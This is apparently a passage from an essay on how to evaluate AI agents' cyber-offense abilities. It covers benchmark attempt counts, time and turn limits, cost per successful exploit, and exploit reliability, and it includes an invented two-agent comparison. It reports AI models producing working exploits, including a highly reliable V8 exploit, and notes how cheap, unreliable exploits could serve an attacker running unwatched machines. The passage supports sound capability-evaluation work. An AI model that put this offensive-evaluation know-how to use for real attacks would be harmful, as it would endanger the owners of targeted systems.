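**Attempts.** Evaluations differ in how many attempts they allow and how they score them. ExploitGym gives an agent one session per task. In Anthropic's results on SCONE-bench, a benchmark of attacks on smart contracts (programs that control money on a blockchain), a model had eight trials and the best one counted. Irregular publishes two figures for its multi-stage attack scenarios. Astra succeeded at least once on 9 of 10 scenarios, but its average success rate was 59%, so the first figure alone would make the model look far more reliable than it was.

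The number of resets and the number of exploit runs within a session also matter, as the formula for repeated attempts shows. A server can log both automatically.

A time limit in hours doesn't fix how much work a model can do, because a faster service lets it do more before the deadline. OpenAI ran ExploitGym on an internal service that returned the model's answers faster than its public one, then adjusted the reported times to match the public speed. Some of the adjusted times exceeded the limit, although every run had stopped on time. If a model answered twice as fast and spent nearly all its time generating answers, a two-hour session would contain almost four hours of work at the ordinary speed. A report should therefore include the amount of text the model generated or the number of calls to it, as well as the hours.

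Turn limits can also change how models compare. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, the gap between two models on ExploitBench narrows when the limit rises from 300 to 600 turns. A low limit can make a slow but capable model look weak.

Wang and colleagues publish the average estimated cost of successful runs and of all runs for every model except Mythos Preview. The average for successful runs is misleading because it omits the money spent on failures. Multiplying the average for all runs by 898 gives the cost of the whole benchmark, and dividing that total by the number of successes gives the cost per success, including failures.

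| Model | Average cost of a successful run | Total cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $22.99 | $259 |
| GPT-5.4 | $12.20 | $423 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $8.64 | $436 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $8.56 | $675 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8.08 | $1,303 |
| GLM-5.1 | $3.75 | $1,435 |

Including the cost of failed runs exactly reverses the order of the models. GPT-5.5's successful runs cost the most, but it has the lowest cost per working exploit because it fails less often. Opus 4.7 had fewer successes than Opus 4.6 but cost a third as much per success, because it spends little on tasks it gives up. These figures combine all three types of target. Kernel successes probably cost more, at least for the models that had hardly any.

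An evaluator can measure an exploit's reliability only if the agent submits a complete program. An agent that types commands one at a time may capture a flag without leaving anything the evaluator can rerun, so the instructions should ask for the program as well as the flag.

Agents can write very reliable exploits. Cheng and colleagues describe a V8 bug whose publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, and Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, who helped create ExploitBench, had discussed the same approach with the person who first exploited the bug, but they dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview's exploit and the older ones would score the same in a count of captured flags.

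An invented example shows how much these figures can matter. Agents A and B each capture 20 flags on the 193 kernel tasks, all through the intended bug, so their scores are the same. Agent A studies each bug at length and attacks the target only when its exploit is nearly finished. Agent B tries many rough versions and keeps the first that works. For simplicity, the example assumes that all of an agent's exploits are equally reliable.

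| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags captured, all of them successes | 20 | 20 |
| Average attempts before each flag | 3 | 40 |
| Average cost per task, failures included | $30 | $12 |
| Reliability on fresh instances | 80% | 8% |
| Expected flags if each exploit gets one attempt | 16 | 1.6 |
| Expected flags if each exploit gets three attempts | 19.8 | 4.4 |

Agent B spends $2,316 on the whole test, or $116 per flag, while Agent A spends $5,790, or $290 per flag. But an attacker who gets only one attempt per machine would expect 16 flags from Agent A's exploits and fewer than two from Agent B's. With each agent's spending unchanged, the cost per flag would then be about $360 for Agent A and $1,450 for Agent B.

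Agent B might still be the more worrying of the two in the hands of an attacker with thousands of unwatched machines. Its finished exploits need an average of 12.5 attempts per flag, but that matters little if nobody notices the crashes, and they cost less than half as much to produce as the other agent's.

To tell these agents apart, the evaluator only needs to run each of the 20 exploits 20 times on fresh instances. At two minutes per attempt, the 400 attempts per agent would take a little over 13 hours on a single VM, or less than an hour on 16. Twenty runs can't establish one exploit's reliability precisely, but they are easily enough to distinguish 80% from 8%.
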